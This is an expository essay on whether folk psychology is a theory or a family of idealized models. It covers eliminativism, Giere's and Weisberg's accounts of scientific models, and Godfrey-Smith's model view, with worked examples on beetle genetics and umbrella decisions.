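# Folk psychology as a family of idealized models

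## Folk psychology and the argument that beliefs do not exist

Folk psychology is the everyday ability to describe, explain and predict people by attributing beliefs, desires, feelings and similar states to them. Suppose a woman reaches her garden gate, looks up at the sky, goes back indoors and comes out with an umbrella. A neighbour watching can explain this by saying that she thinks it is going to rain and wants to stay dry. He can also predict that she will probably open the umbrella when the rain starts, and infer that she would have left it indoors if she had thought the clouds were clearing. He needs no training to do this, and no knowledge of her brain.

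Many of the states that turn up in such explanations are propositional attitudes, mental states directed at a content that a that-clause expresses. The woman believes that it will rain. The neighbour, who has a brown lawn, hopes that it will rain, and somebody with a leaking roof fears that it will rain. The content is the same each time and the attitude differs. (Pains and moods belong to folk psychology as well, but a headache is not a headache that anything.)

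Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what the neighbour's skill consists of. According to the theory-theory, folk psychology rests on the interpreter's grasp of a theory of how minds work. The neighbour knows some general principles about how people form beliefs and how beliefs and desires lead to action, and he applies them to the case of the umbrella much as an engineer applies mechanics to a bridge. The main rival since the mid-1980s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997), has been simulation theory, the view that we understand others by running our own reasoning on their assumed beliefs and desires. On this account, the neighbour uses his own mind and needs no general principles about minds. He pretends to expect rain, lets his own decision-making run without acting on the outcome, and finds that he would fetch an umbrella.

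If folk psychology is a theory, it could be false. Eliminativists hold that it is radically false and that beliefs and desires therefore do not exist, any more than witches do. The consequences would reach well outside philosophy. One might explain why Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation by saying that he wanted to abolish slavery, or that he thought it would weaken the Confederacy. Stich and Ravenscroft (1994) point out in *What is folk psychology?* that neither explanation can be right if there are no wants or thoughts.

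### The argument in four premises

Eliminativists have not always been careful about how their claims hang together, and Stich and Ravenscroft complain about this. With the steps spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. Folk psychology is a theory.
2. The word "belief" means whatever plays the role that this theory describes.
3. The theory is radically false.
4. The posits of a radically false theory, meaning the things it introduces in order to explain what we observe, do not exist.

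So beliefs do not exist, and the same goes for desires, hopes and the rest.

The best-known case for all this comes from the philosopher Paul Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*. He starts from the fact that people explain and predict one another remarkably well. Explanations presuppose laws, he argues, at least rough ones, that connect the thing cited with the thing explained. And one can write the laws of folk psychology down. Here is one of his, lightly paraphrased:

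*For any person x and any propositions p and q: if x believes that p, and x believes that if p then q, then, barring confusion, distraction and so on, x believes that q.*

Churchland compares this to a law of mechanics: for any body x, force f and mass m, if x has mass m and suffers a net force f, then x accelerates at f/m. Both laws have blanks, which are filled by numbers in mechanics and by propositions in folk psychology. The law of mechanics gets its content from an arithmetical relation between the numbers (division), just as the folk-psychological law gets its content from a logical relation between the propositions (entailment). He thought the parallel so plain that it was a mystery why philosophers had taken until the late twentieth century to notice it.

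Ordinary people do not find it obvious that they understand minds through a theory. Nobody remembers learning one, and a parent asked for the principles of mind that she taught her children would not know where to begin. Stich and Ravenscroft trace the idea to two sources. The first is a fable that the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars told in 1956. Our imaginary ancestors can talk only about public objects and behaviour until one of them, Jones, proposes that silent but intelligent behaviour comes from inner episodes, a kind of unspoken speech. Jones teaches the others to apply his theory to one another, and then to themselves, until they can report their own thoughts without observing their own behaviour. People with such a history could talk about their minds just as we do, and their sincere reports could still be wrong. The second source is cognitive science, where researchers routinely explain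 a skill, such as telling a grammatical sentence from an ungrammatical one, by rules that people use without being able to state them. If our theory of mind is tacit in this way, we should not expect the parent to be able to recite it.

The argument depends on Churchland's premise that the laws in which a theoretical term appears fix what the term means. David Lewis worked out a version of this for mental terms, in which "belief" names whatever state comes close enough to fitting the platitudes that everyone accepts about belief. If no state comes close enough, the word names nothing. The premise also blocks the reply that most people would make first, which is that they can tell they have beliefs by looking inward. On Churchland's view, an introspective report is a habit of response phrased in the vocabulary of a theory the person has learned, so it is only as good as that theory. People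 were once equally certain that they could see the sphere of the stars turn around them every night, though no such sphere exists.

### Churchland's case that the theory is false

Churchland has three complaints against folk psychology. The first is that it does not explain mental illness, creative imagination, differences in intelligence, the purpose of sleep, perceptual illusions, how people catch a fly ball on the run, or how memory finds the relevant item so quickly. Learning is a particular problem. Folk psychology treats learning as the handling and storing of propositional attitudes, but an infant has to learn how to handle them in the first place, so folk psychology cannot explain the earliest and most basic kind of learning.

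Churchland also argues from history. People once explained the wind by its anger and the moon by its jealousy, and they meant it literally. Over the last two or three thousand years, they have come to reserve such explanations almost entirely for humans and the higher animals. Even there, Churchland writes, we explain behaviour hardly any better than Sophocles did, so a theory with many open problems has made little progress in twenty-five centuries.

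Churchland thought folk psychology's greatest weakness was its poor fit with the rest of science. Particle physics, chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience combine into a single account of the human animal, and parts of that account already explain perception and motor control. Beliefs and desires so far have no place in it, and Churchland saw no sign that anyone would reduce them to something that account includes.

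The list of unexplained phenomena is the weakest part of Churchland's case. A theory of tides is not false because it fails to explain earthquakes, and folk psychology makes few claims about most of the items on the list. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* reports, Terence Horgan and James Woodward made this reply in 1985 and also disputed the charge of stagnation, arguing that folk psychology has prompted fruitful research in scientific psychology. Churchland grants that explanatory failures, even on this scale, do not yet show that the theory is false. The poor fit with neuroscience is more serious, since two accounts of the causes of one action should connect somewhere. But there may be a connection that nobody has found, and Churchland says he cannot rule out a successful reduction. He concludes that folk psychology is a serious candidate for elimination,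 which is a much weaker claim than the premise that it is radically false.

A theory can be badly wrong about things that do exist, so showing that folk psychology is false would not be enough to show that beliefs do not exist. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), who are sympathetic to eliminativist arguments, explain this problem in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*. Astronomers before Copernicus were very wrong about the planets, but it would be absurd to conclude that the planets they spoke of do not exist. Phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning bodies gave off, does not exist. The difference lies in the successor theory. Modern astronomy contains things that we can recognise as Ptolemy's planets, whereas modern chemistry contains nothing enough like phlogiston to deserve the name. Ramsey and colleagues know of no general rule for how much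 likeness is enough and admit that the answer is "a judgment call."

Premise 4 is therefore too strong. An eliminativist must also show that the better theory will contain nothing that resembles a belief. Churchland expected such a theory in 1981 but didn't have one, whereas Ramsey and colleagues later had a candidate.

### Beliefs and neural networks

They first define belief as folk psychology understands it. A belief is a state that has content, helps to cause other mental states and actions, and is discrete, meaning that a person can gain or lose it more or less on its own and that it can be active on one occasion and inactive on another. They call this combination propositional modularity. Henry, for example, wakes from a nap having forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, but nothing else. Inspector Clouseau hears the butler say that he spent the evening at the village hotel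 and came back on the morning train. Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, and he concludes that the butler is lying. He may have reasoned from the hotel, the train, or both. We may never find out which, but in ordinary thinking about minds there is an answer, and one of the two beliefs may have led him to his conclusion while the other played no part.

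Ramsey and colleagues then built a small neural network, a set of simple units joined by connections of different strengths, or weights. It had 16 input units, four "hidden" units in the middle and one output unit. They coded each of 16 propositions as a string of 16 ones and zeros, half for the animal and half for the property, and trained the network to tell the ten true ones ("Dogs have fur") from the six false ones ("Fish have legs"). After training, the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also correctly classified "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false, though neither was in the training set.

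The information that dogs have fur has no location of its own in this network. Every answer draws on many weights and several hidden units, and each weight contributes to the answers about many propositions. Ramsey and colleagues therefore argue that it makes no sense to ask whether the stored information about fish played a part when the network evaluated the sentence about dogs. They trained a second network on the same 16 propositions plus "Fish have eggs". In a traditional model of memory, one could point to the added item, but the weights of these two networks differed in many places, and none of the differences could be identified as the new belief. If human memory works like this, there is no fact about which belief influenced Clouseau, and nothing in his head to identify with either belief.

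The obvious reply is that beliefs are somewhere other than the weights, but the two candidates considered here each lack something beliefs are supposed to have. The first is the pattern of activity in the network's four hidden units. When the first network receives "Dogs have fur", the pattern it produces could be the belief, but it lasts only while the network is processing the sentence. Most people have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials while hardly ever thinking about it. The second candidate, a standing disposition to produce the pattern, would last long enough. But all such dispositions depend on the same weights, so one cannot be active while another is inactive.

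Ramsey and colleagues argued that if human memory is a network of this sort, and if the network describes cognition itself and not just how the brain implements it, then there are no beliefs. They took no position on whether memory is like that, and they called their own networks tiny toys. They also conceded that finding a hidden but discrete code in such networks would seriously undermine the argument.

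The philosopher Frances Egan (1995) disputes the inference itself in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*. Even if no separate part of the network stands for a proposition, the representation of that proposition could be spread across the network and still be a cause. She compares the gene for sickle cell anaemia. Geneticists treat it as a single thing with a distinct effect, although the complicated set of chemical structures that makes it up may have no distinct role from a biochemist's point of view. Beliefs might likewise be separate causes at the level at which we talk about people, even if they are scattered across units and weights. She also cites work by Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel on a very simple distributed network in which one can add or delete a single representation, as happened with Henry and his keys. Egan seems to have the better argument, because the network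 argument works only if folk psychology includes a claim about how the brain stores beliefs, and the neighbour with his theory about the umbrella does not seem to have made one.

### Denying that folk psychology is a theory

Egan accepts the first premise, that folk psychology is a theory about the inner causes of behaviour, and counts being able to accept it as an advantage of her position. She argues that the theory implies so little about how the brain realises beliefs that no discovery about networks threatens it. Horgan and Woodward also defend the theory against the charge that it is false. Like Churchland, all three ask whether folk psychology is true, but they reach a different answer.

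Godfrey-Smith (2005), in *Folk Psychology as a Model*, rejects the question of whether folk psychology is true. A theory, as philosophers usually understand the word, makes claims about the world. A model, in his sense, is a hypothetical structure that people compare with real systems, and it contains no claims until somebody adds a view about how it matches its target. If folk psychology is a model, it is neither true nor false, so the premise that it is radically false does not apply. Stich and Ravenscroft had already noted that "if folk psychology makes no claims, it makes no false claims." The paper therefore aims, according to its abstract, to dissolve the eliminativism debate of the 1980s. Someone who defends folk psychology as a theory has to worry about what neuroscientists will find, because their findings could show that it is false. On Godfrey-Smith's view, the findings bear only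 on what particular people claim when they use the model, and people can use it for a long time without claiming much.

Godfrey-Smith places the basic version of his proposal in the theory-theory camp because he agrees with theory-theorists, against pure simulation theorists, that interpreters rely on some general understanding of how minds work. But he denies that this understanding is a theory in the sense of a body of claims, and premise 1 supports the rest of the argument only if it is one.

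According to the encyclopedia's entry on eliminative materialism, the position does not strictly require that people have a folk theory. It requires only the weaker assumption that people have concepts of mental states, and that those concepts assign properties to states people take to be real. When a neighbour says that a woman at the gate thinks it is going to rain, he seems to be saying something about her, however he reached that conclusion. If he is, he can be wrong about her, and in principle everyone who has ever made such a remark could be wrong too.

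## What a scientific model is and how it differs from a theory

Godfrey-Smith's reply to the eliminativist depends on a difference between models and theories that ordinary usage blurs. Physicists call their best theory of elementary particles the standard model, and people say "it's just a model" when they mean that an idea is provisional. Roman Frigg sets both uses aside in *Models and Theories* (2023), and readers need to do the same to follow the argument about folk psychology. If "model" meant "tentative theory", calling folk psychology a model would only mark it as tentative, and a tentative theory can still be radically false.

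A model, in Godfrey-Smith's sense, is a hypothetical structure, which can be a single imagined system or a whole class of them. Its target is the real system that somebody compares it with. Suppose a physicist wants to understand the pendulum in her wall clock. She imagines a pendulum with a weightless string and a bob that takes up no space, works out how it would swing, and compares the result with the real one. The imaginary pendulum is the model and the one in the clock is the target.

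A physicist who models a pendulum with a weightless string knows that every real string weighs something. The weightless string is an idealization, a deliberate departure from the truth about the target that keeps a model simple or useful. Some philosophers distinguish idealization from abstraction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* describes as leaving out a feature without saying anything false about it. The physicist abstracts from the pendulum's colour, for example, by leaving it out of her model.

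### Descriptions, models and hypotheses

Godfrey-Smith starts from the philosopher of science Ronald Giere's account of models, which has three parts: a description, the model it specifies, and a separate claim about how the model resembles something real.

*How Models Are Used to Represent Reality* (Giere, 2004) uses the equation F = −kx, in which the force pulling an object back towards its resting point is proportional to its distance x from that point. The equation describes an abstract object, the simple harmonic oscillator, and not yet anything in the world. A physicist could apply this model to a pendulum with a small swing, a weight on a spring, the end of a beam or a molecule made of two atoms. To say something about the world, she has to pick out a real system, such as a particular weight on a spring, and claim that it resembles the model. Saying that x is the position of a weight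 on a spring isn't enough, because the weight and spring could be imaginary.

Giere called such a claim a theoretical hypothesis. It specifies in which respects and how closely a real system is similar to a model. In *Similarity and Scientific Representation*, Toon (2012) quotes an example from Giere's earlier work: the earth and the moon have positions and velocities very close to those of two particles in a Newtonian model.

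Suppose a half-kilogram weight hangs from a spring with a stiffness of 20 newtons per metre. In the model, the weight takes 2π√(m/k) seconds, or about 0.99 seconds, to go down and up again. If a stopwatch gives 1.02 seconds for the real weight, the claim that the two periods agree to within 5 per cent is true, but the claim that they agree to within 1 per cent is false. The equation and the imaginary spring are the same for both claims.

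The physicist's claims about the real spring are all in her hypothesis, which she can change without changing the model. This distinction between models and claims also affects Churchland's comparison of his laws of belief to the law that acceleration is force divided by mass. According to Giere, even this law of mechanics makes no claim about the world on its own, since it does not specify what counts as a force or a mass. He treats it as a template for building models, and argues that as a universal generalization it would be either empty or false.

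Hypotheses have to specify the respects in which a model resembles its target, because no model resembles its target in every way. James Watson built his model of DNA from tin and cardboard without suggesting that DNA is made of them. The model's angles were also slightly off, but they were close enough to support the conclusion that DNA is a double helix. How a scientist should model something also depends on her purpose. The best-fitting models of water flowing through pipes treat it as a continuous fluid, but modeling Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid, requires molecules. Giere therefore holds that a model represents part of the world only because somebody uses it to do so for some purpose.

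Philosophers disagree about what kind of thing an imaginary pendulum is. Giere calls it an abstract object made by humans, no more mysterious than a planned trip to the supermarket, which is still a plan even if nobody goes. Martin Thomson-Jones objects, as Frigg reports, that an abstract object has no location in space and so cannot have a length or swing. Others liken models to characters in fiction. Godfrey-Smith, in *Reduction in Real Life*, takes scientists' way of talking at face value. An author who opens a paper by asking readers to imagine an infinite population of asexual organisms is asking them to consider a fictional system that the author can describe exactly. The dispute probably does not need to be settled here, since a physicist can work out what period an imaginary pendulum would have if it existed and compare that with the period of a real one.

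### The one-locus model of natural selection

Godfrey-Smith's scientific example is the one-locus model of natural selection. A locus is a place on a chromosome, and alleles are the variants of a gene that can occupy it. Imagine a population of beetles with two alleles, A and a, at one locus. Each beetle carries two copies of the gene, so it is AA, Aa or aa. Let p be the share of A among all the copies in the population, and suppose p is 0.5.

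If the beetles mate at random, producing a young beetle is like drawing two gene copies from a very large bag. The chance of AA is p², the chance of Aa is 2p(1 − p), and the chance of aa is (1 − p)². Suppose aa beetles survive to breed only 80 per cent as often as the others. Their fitness is 0.8, and the fitness of AA and Aa beetles is 1.

| Genotype | Share of the young | Fitness | Share × fitness |
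|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Aa | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| aa | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.20 |

The last column adds up to 0.95, the mean fitness of the population. All the gene copies in surviving AA beetles are A, and so are half of those in surviving Aa beetles. The next value of p is therefore (0.25 + 0.25)/0.95, or about 0.526.

This is one imaginary population. As Godfrey-Smith points out, what biologists call "the" one-locus model is a large class of such populations with the same ingredients. A biologist who knows the model well can set up new cases and work out how they behave. With fitnesses of 0.9, 1 and 0.8, for example, neither allele disappears and p settles at two thirds. With the original fitnesses, A keeps spreading, but more and more slowly. Once p reaches 0.9, a generation of selection raises it only to about 0.902, because most of the remaining copies of a are in Aa beetles,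 which survive as well as AA beetles.

The model's population is infinite, its members mate at random, and their fitnesses stay constant from one generation to the next. No real population meets all these conditions. The infinite size keeps chance out of the calculation. In a real population of 50 beetles, chance differences in which beetles breed typically shift p by about 0.05 in a generation, roughly twice the effect of selection in the example. With 50,000 beetles the typical shift is under 0.002, so assuming an infinite population introduces little error. Real beetles may also prefer mates that resemble them, and being aa may be a handicap only in cold winters.

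### One model under two construals

A construal is how a user takes a model to represent its target. Suppose two biologists, Ines and Tom, study a small island's beetles, which breed once a year, and find that p has risen from 0.5 to 0.526. Both use the one-locus model with fitnesses of 1, 1 and 0.8. Ines has to forecast how common A will be in ten years, and she uses the model only to calculate later frequencies from this year's. Tom thinks the model shows that A is spreading because aa beetles die sooner.

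Now suppose that aa beetles live as long as the others and that A is spreading because of a ferry. Every year, one in nineteen of the beetles that breed on the island is a new arrival from the mainland, where all beetles are AA. This also raises p from 0.5 to 0.526 in the first year. After ten years, p reaches about 0.709. Ines's forecast for that year is 0.697, which is off by little more than 0.01. Tom, however, is wrong about what has been happening on the island, even though he and Ines used the same model, with the same numbers, for the same target.

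Michael Weisberg divides a construal into four parts, as Irvine (2016) explains in *Model-Based Theorising in Cognitive Neuroscience*. The user matches parts of the model to parts of the target (p stands for the share of A on the island) and decides which aspects of the target the model should cover (gene frequencies, say, but not the number of beetles). She also sets two standards of accuracy, one for the model's output and one for its internal structure. Ines and Tom could agree about everything except the standard for internal structure. Many construals fall between theirs. Godfrey-Smith, for example, mentions a scientist who expects a model to match the target's basic architecture but not its details.

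### Why scientists idealize

Weisberg's *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007) distinguishes the kinds by the scientist's goal and reason for distorting the truth. Rohwer and Rice's *Hypothetical Pattern Idealization and Explanatory Models* (2013) describes his scheme before criticising it.

Scientists sometimes simplify because they could not otherwise do the calculation. Weisberg calls this Galilean idealization. Galileo wanted to know how bodies fall when nothing resists them, but he had no vacuum, so he studied a case with as little resistance as he could get and took it to be close enough. Scientists who idealize this way still want a fully accurate account, and they expect to remove the distortions as mathematics and computers improve.

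That is often harder than it sounds. In *Deidealization*, Tarja Knuuttila and Mary Morgan treat the idea that scientists can simply reverse an idealization as too simple and often misguided. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, find the standard account of deidealization itself too idealized, though they think scientists can justify their use of idealized models in less demanding ways. For example, a biologist who wants to drop the assumption of an infinite beetle population cannot just write in the number 50. Chance now affects which beetles breed, so instead of 0.526 she gets a range of possible values with a probability for each, and she has in effect built a different model.

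In minimalist idealization, a scientist keeps only the causes that make a difference to what she wants to explain, and does not plan to put the others back. The philosopher Michael Strevens thinks that the false parts of such a model are useful because they show what does not matter. For example, physicists explain the behaviour of a thin gas by assuming that its molecules never collide. The same assumption can be an idealization of either kind. One biologist may assume that a population is infinite because she cannot handle the mathematics of chance, while another assumes it because chance hardly matters among 50,000 beetles.

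Weisberg also describes multiple-models idealization, in which scientists build several models that contradict one another and do not expect any of them to turn out best. The US National Weather Service forecasts with three incompatible models because doing so makes its predictions more accurate. In other cases, scientists use several models because their aims conflict. The ecologist Richard Levins argued in 1966 that model builders have to make trade-offs, such as giving up some generality to gain precision.

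Rohwer and Rice argue that the scheme leaves out models that have no particular target. Their example is the Hawk-Dove game, which John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced to help explain why animals of the same species so often hold back when they fight. Hawks fight until they get hurt or the opponent retreats, whereas doves display and retreat if the opponent attacks. Winning raises an animal's fitness by V, and an injury lowers it by C, which is larger than V. Hawks do well among doves and badly among other hawks, so the population settles when a fraction V/C of its members are hawks. If C is twice V, half of them are doves. The game shows that selection acting on individuals could produce restraint. Rohwer and Rice deny that it is supposed to describe how restraint evolved in any actual species, and they think making it more realistic would spoil it, because it would then cover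 fewer cases.

Rice (2019) argues in *Models Don't Decompose That Way* that a model usually can't be sorted into true parts that explain and false parts that do no harm. In the one-locus model, the lower survival of aa beetles might be real and the assumption of random mating false, but the figure of 0.526 depends on both, because it is calculated by multiplying the fitnesses by the proportions that random mating produces.

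### Is all theorizing modelling?

Giere meant his picture to cover scientific theorizing in general, which places him in the tradition of the semantic view of theories. On this view, every scientific theory is best understood as a family of models rather than a set of sentences. One standard objection to treating theories as sets of sentences is that any change in wording would then produce a new theory. Unlike Giere, most defenders of the semantic view take models to be mathematical structures and describe their fit with the world using exact notions such as isomorphism, a one-to-one matching of elements that preserves the relations among them.

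If the semantic view is right, calling folk psychology a model does little to rebut eliminativism. Every theory, including the theory of phlogiston, would be a family of models, so folk psychology could be a family of models and still be a theory in the sense the eliminativist needs.

Godfrey-Smith and Weisberg hold instead that modelling is one scientific strategy among several. They contrast it with theorizing that deals directly with the thing under study, and Irvine goes through Weisberg's examples. Dmitri Mendeleev used the known properties of actual chemical elements to arrange them in the periodic table. If he arranged them correctly, anything he discovered by studying the table was a discovery about the elements. Vito Volterra wanted to understand the fish of the Adriatic. On Weisberg's telling, he started by writing down equations for imaginary populations of predators and prey,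 rather than by looking for patterns in the data. He found that reducing both populations raises the proportion of prey, which meant that sharks in the Adriatic should do especially well when people fish less.

Volterra's model is hard to fit into the semantic view because it is hard to see which theory's family of models it would belong to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he needed only common-sense assumptions about predators and prey and some mathematics, and he used no theory of how populations grow or interact. Godfrey-Smith thinks scientists turn to this indirect strategy especially when a system is complicated and they know little about how it works. Models are often useful early in an investigation, and an account of the actual mechanism may later replace them.

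Irvine finds the contrast too sharp. She draws on work by Knuuttila and Andrea Loettgers, who compared Volterra with Alfred Lotka. Lotka arrived at the same equations from a general mathematical template, which he applied to chemistry as well as biology, while Volterra was trying to explain changes in particular populations of fish and sharks. Irvine argues that researchers in cognitive neuroscience have a target in mind from the start and use their models to represent it directly. She seems to be right that modellers need not set the real world aside while they work. But even if Volterra was thinking of the Adriatic the whole time, he could still have left open how closely its fish matched his equations. Godfrey-Smith's argument depends only on this distinction between the model and the claims people make with it.

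### The objection that similarity is too vague

Critics have long objected to Giere's reliance on similarity. The philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out that any two things share some property, so everything is similar to everything else. In Toon's example, the printed letters "D.N.A." and a DNA molecule are both smaller than five centimetres and both contain carbon, but the letters are not a model of the molecule. Giere accepts the point and replies that the user has to specify which respects and degrees of similarity count.

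Frigg thinks this reply makes similarity unnecessary, because the user's hypothesis could assert some other relation between model and target and Giere's account would deal with Goodman's problem just as well. Toon argues that naming the respects in which two things are similar is not enough to make one a model of the other. Suppose a customer inspects one car in a showroom and concludes that another from the same production line has the same engine size and top speed. She has a purpose and has named the respects, but she has compared the cars without using one to represent the other. *What is Physics For?* (2026) lists similarity alongside alternative accounts based on shared structure and on the inferences that a representation allows. Frigg's and Toon's objections to Giere's account as a definition of representation are serious, but they do not show that hypotheses about similarity are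 empty, since the customer's conclusion about the second car is definite and could be false.

Weisberg has tried to make similarity itself precise. The scientist lists the features that matter and scores the model M against the target T:

*S(M, T) = θ·f(features they share) − α·f(features only M has) − β·f(features only T has)*

Here f gives each set of features a number, for example by counting them, and θ, α and β are weights. Suppose all the weights are 1, the one-locus model and the island share four listed features, only the model has an infinite population, and only the island has a ferry. The score is 4 − 1 − 1 = 2. Ines, who does not care about the ferry, could leave it off her list and get 3. Weisberg gives no general rule for drawing up the list. Wendy Parker, whose criticism Frigg reports, adds that the formula counts features as shared only if they are exactly the same. If the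 real p is 0.53 and the model gives 0.526, they do not match unless the scientist has already listed "between 0.52 and 0.54" as a feature. In that case she has decided in advance what counts as similar, so the formula records her judgement and cannot replace it. Paul Teller concludes that a general account of similarity is neither possible nor necessary, because the details of each case settle which similarities are relevant.

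Godfrey-Smith even considers the vagueness an advantage. Scientists who know little about a system often want to describe a model and say that the system works something like it. They can work out the model in detail while staying cautious about how closely the system resembles it. Ines and Tom could share their equations for years without agreeing on why A is spreading. If using the model required them to claim an exact match of structure, they would have to assume at the start what they were trying to find out.

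If a biologist says that the island is something like the one-locus model without saying in what respect, no count of beetles can show that she is wrong, but she has told her colleagues almost nothing about the island. Her vagueness is useful only if somebody can later make the claim more precise, as Tom could by marking some aa beetles and recording how long they live.

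## Godfrey-Smith's account: one core model, many versions and construals

Godfrey-Smith thinks that the neighbour who watches the woman with the umbrella has an ability much like that of a biologist who knows the one-locus model well. He calls this ability facility with a model. The neighbour understands a general pattern with many possible instances and can quickly put one together for the person in front of him. *On Folk Psychology and Mental Representation* (Godfrey-Smith 2004) roughly sketches the idea, and the 2005 paper develops it.

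He is cautious about how far the comparison with science goes. Folk psychology may resemble scientific modelling closely or only loosely, and he thinks some of his points need no more than a partial likeness. He also considers a bolder possibility, which is that people have a basic capacity for understanding complicated things by imagining simpler ones. Scientists would then use an elaborate form of this capacity and everyone else a rudimentary form, and folk psychology could work through models without being much like science. He takes no position on whether people's knowledge of the model is tacit. (Heidi Maibom, who had applied Giere's account of models to folk psychology two years earlier, was mainly interested in how people can know folk psychology without being able to state its laws.)

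### Building a psychological profile

On this account, the core of folk psychology is the belief-desire model, in which perception shapes beliefs, and beliefs and desires together lead to action. Its main ingredients are states whose contents are expressed by that-clauses, such as beliefs and preferences, and these states stand in logical relations to one another. The model also includes emotions, sensations and moods. Because the core model describes nobody in particular, an interpreter applies it by constructing a psychological profile, which fills in the model for one individual on one occasion.

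Two colleagues might wonder why Petra turned down a promotion. One suggests that Petra thinks the new job is in Leeds and wants her daughter to finish at her current school. An agent with that belief and desire, who also believed that nobody could commute to Leeds, would conclude that she had to move and would say no. The other colleague objects that the job is in their own building. Petra may not know that, so they can still attribute the belief to her. Then he remembers that Petra was at the meeting where the manager announced the location. They remove the belief, and now the imagined Petra accepts the promotion. The real Petra refused it, so they try again, this time giving the imagined Petra a fear of having to manage her friends.

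These colleagues know what Petra did and want a plausible account of how she came to do it. If they had been trying to predict her answer, they could have built the same profiles and worked out what each imagined Petra would decide. Godfrey-Smith points out that people can do much of this explaining and predicting before they have to ask how the profile corresponds to anything in the person's head. Many profiles are much simpler than Petra's, such as "he wants the salt", and others are rich and detailed.

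Churchland would count Petra's reasoning about Leeds as an instance of a law that holds for everybody, barring confusion, distraction and so on. On the model view, the imagined Petra reliably draws such conclusions because the colleagues have imagined her that way. They can leave open whether the real Petra ever put the two beliefs together.

### One decision in two versions

People can add to the core model in various ways, producing versions that differ in internal structure. Godfrey-Smith's main example is degrees of belief. In the simplest version, a person either believes that it will rain or does not. But people with no training in probability also ask "how sure was she?", and so treat belief as coming in degrees. Bayesian theories make the same idea precise by representing degrees of belief as probabilities.

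The choice of version can change the prediction. The woman is at her gate again, this time under a few scattered clouds, and she thinks there is a 0.3 chance of rain. On a scale of how much she minds things, carrying an umbrella all day rates 1 and getting soaked rates 10. The umbrella would keep her completely dry.

If he uses the all-or-nothing version, the neighbour first has to decide whether she believes that it will rain. She thinks dry weather is more than twice as likely as rain, so he decides that she does not believe it will rain. She wants to stay dry and would rather not carry anything. An agent with this profile has no reason to fetch the umbrella, so he predicts that she will go without it.

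In the graded version, the imagined agent weighs each cost by its chance and chooses the option with the lower expected cost.

| | Cost if it rains (0.3) | Cost if it stays dry (0.7) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the umbrella | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Leaves it | 10 | 0 | 3 |

The neighbour now predicts that she will take it. Leaving it would be better for her only if she thought the chance of rain was below 0.1, since 0.1 × 10 = 1.

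If she does take the umbrella, somebody who prefers the all-or-nothing version can repair it by giving her all-or-nothing beliefs about chances. She does not believe that it will rain, but she fully believes that there is a 0.3 chance of rain. Believing that it *might* rain would not be enough, because she would also believe that at a chance of 0.02, when the expected loss from going without the umbrella is only 0.2 and it is not worth carrying. So the neighbour has to put the number into the content of her belief and then add a rule for weighing risks. The two versions then predict the same action, but the graded version gives her a weak belief that it will rain, while the repaired version gives her a full belief about the chance of rain.

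He could also try lowering the bar for belief, so that a person counts as believing that it will rain whenever the chance she gives it makes a precaution worthwhile. For the umbrella, that means any chance above 0.1. But suppose she must also decide that morning whether to call off a picnic, and that calling it off would be a loss of 6 and being rained on there a loss of 10. Calling it off makes sense only if the chance of rain is above 0.6. If she gives rain a chance of 0.3, she would count as believing that it will rain when she decides about the umbrella but not when she decides about the picnic. The first repair is clumsy, but it avoids this result.

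David Lewis thought that people tacitly know a single theory that covers all this. He regarded Bayesian theories as severely idealized versions of parts of folk psychology, and held that folk psychology itself includes the qualifications they need. It also includes conflicting idealizations, since it sometimes treats belief as graded and sometimes does not. Godfrey-Smith objects that this is a lot to expect of knowledge that is supposed to resemble our knowledge of grammar. If folk psychology comes in several versions, nobody needs a hidden theory that reconciles them. The neighbour can use the simple version on most mornings and the graded one when the decision is close.

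### The same profile on the road and in court

A user can change her construal, her view of how the model represents its target, while keeping every belief and desire in the profile the same. Godfrey-Smith contrasts driving with a law court. A driver who wonders whether the man ahead wants to turn left is trying to predict what he will do and hardly cares what is going on in his head. A court may have to ask whether a defendant feared for his life when he fired the fatal shot. The jurors already know that he fired and are trying to find out what inside him led to it. Godfrey-Smith leaves open whether they are justified in making claims that deep.

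The same ascription can occur in both kinds of case. A driver decides that the man ahead wants to turn left, and she brakes. His car swings left and hits a cyclist. The ascription was good enough for the driver because it correctly predicted where the car would go. But if the man had meant to drive straight on and jerked the wheel when he sneezed, a court that accepted the same ascription would be badly wrong about him. The driver is in the same position as Ines with her beetle forecast, and the court is in Tom's.

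Godfrey-Smith suggests that people tend to adopt strong construals when assigning responsibility and can make do with weak ones when they only want to predict, with some kinds of explanation in between. They may do this without noticing. Two people discussing somebody's motives may begin with almost no construal and drift towards a stronger one once they start asking why. The construal also depends on the target. People apply the same model to a neighbour, his dog and his political faction, but they would not naturally expect the same kind of match in all three.

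Version and construal vary independently. An umbrella seller might use the graded version to forecast his sales without caring whether anything in his customers' heads has a value of 0.3. A psychologist might take the same version to describe the brain and look for a state that grows stronger as the clouds gather. When Ramsey and colleagues looked in their network for a separate, stored belief that dogs have fur, they were using an all-or-nothing version under a very strong construal. The woman's decision to take her umbrella doesn't show which construal is right, because the seller and the psychologist would both have predicted it.

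The distinction also raises the possibility that children learn to use the model before they have any view about how it matches people. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Godfrey-Smith that the evidence does not support this. He accepts that a model view is compatible with many accounts of how children develop, and he limits his hypothesis to normal adults.

### What folk psychology is committed to

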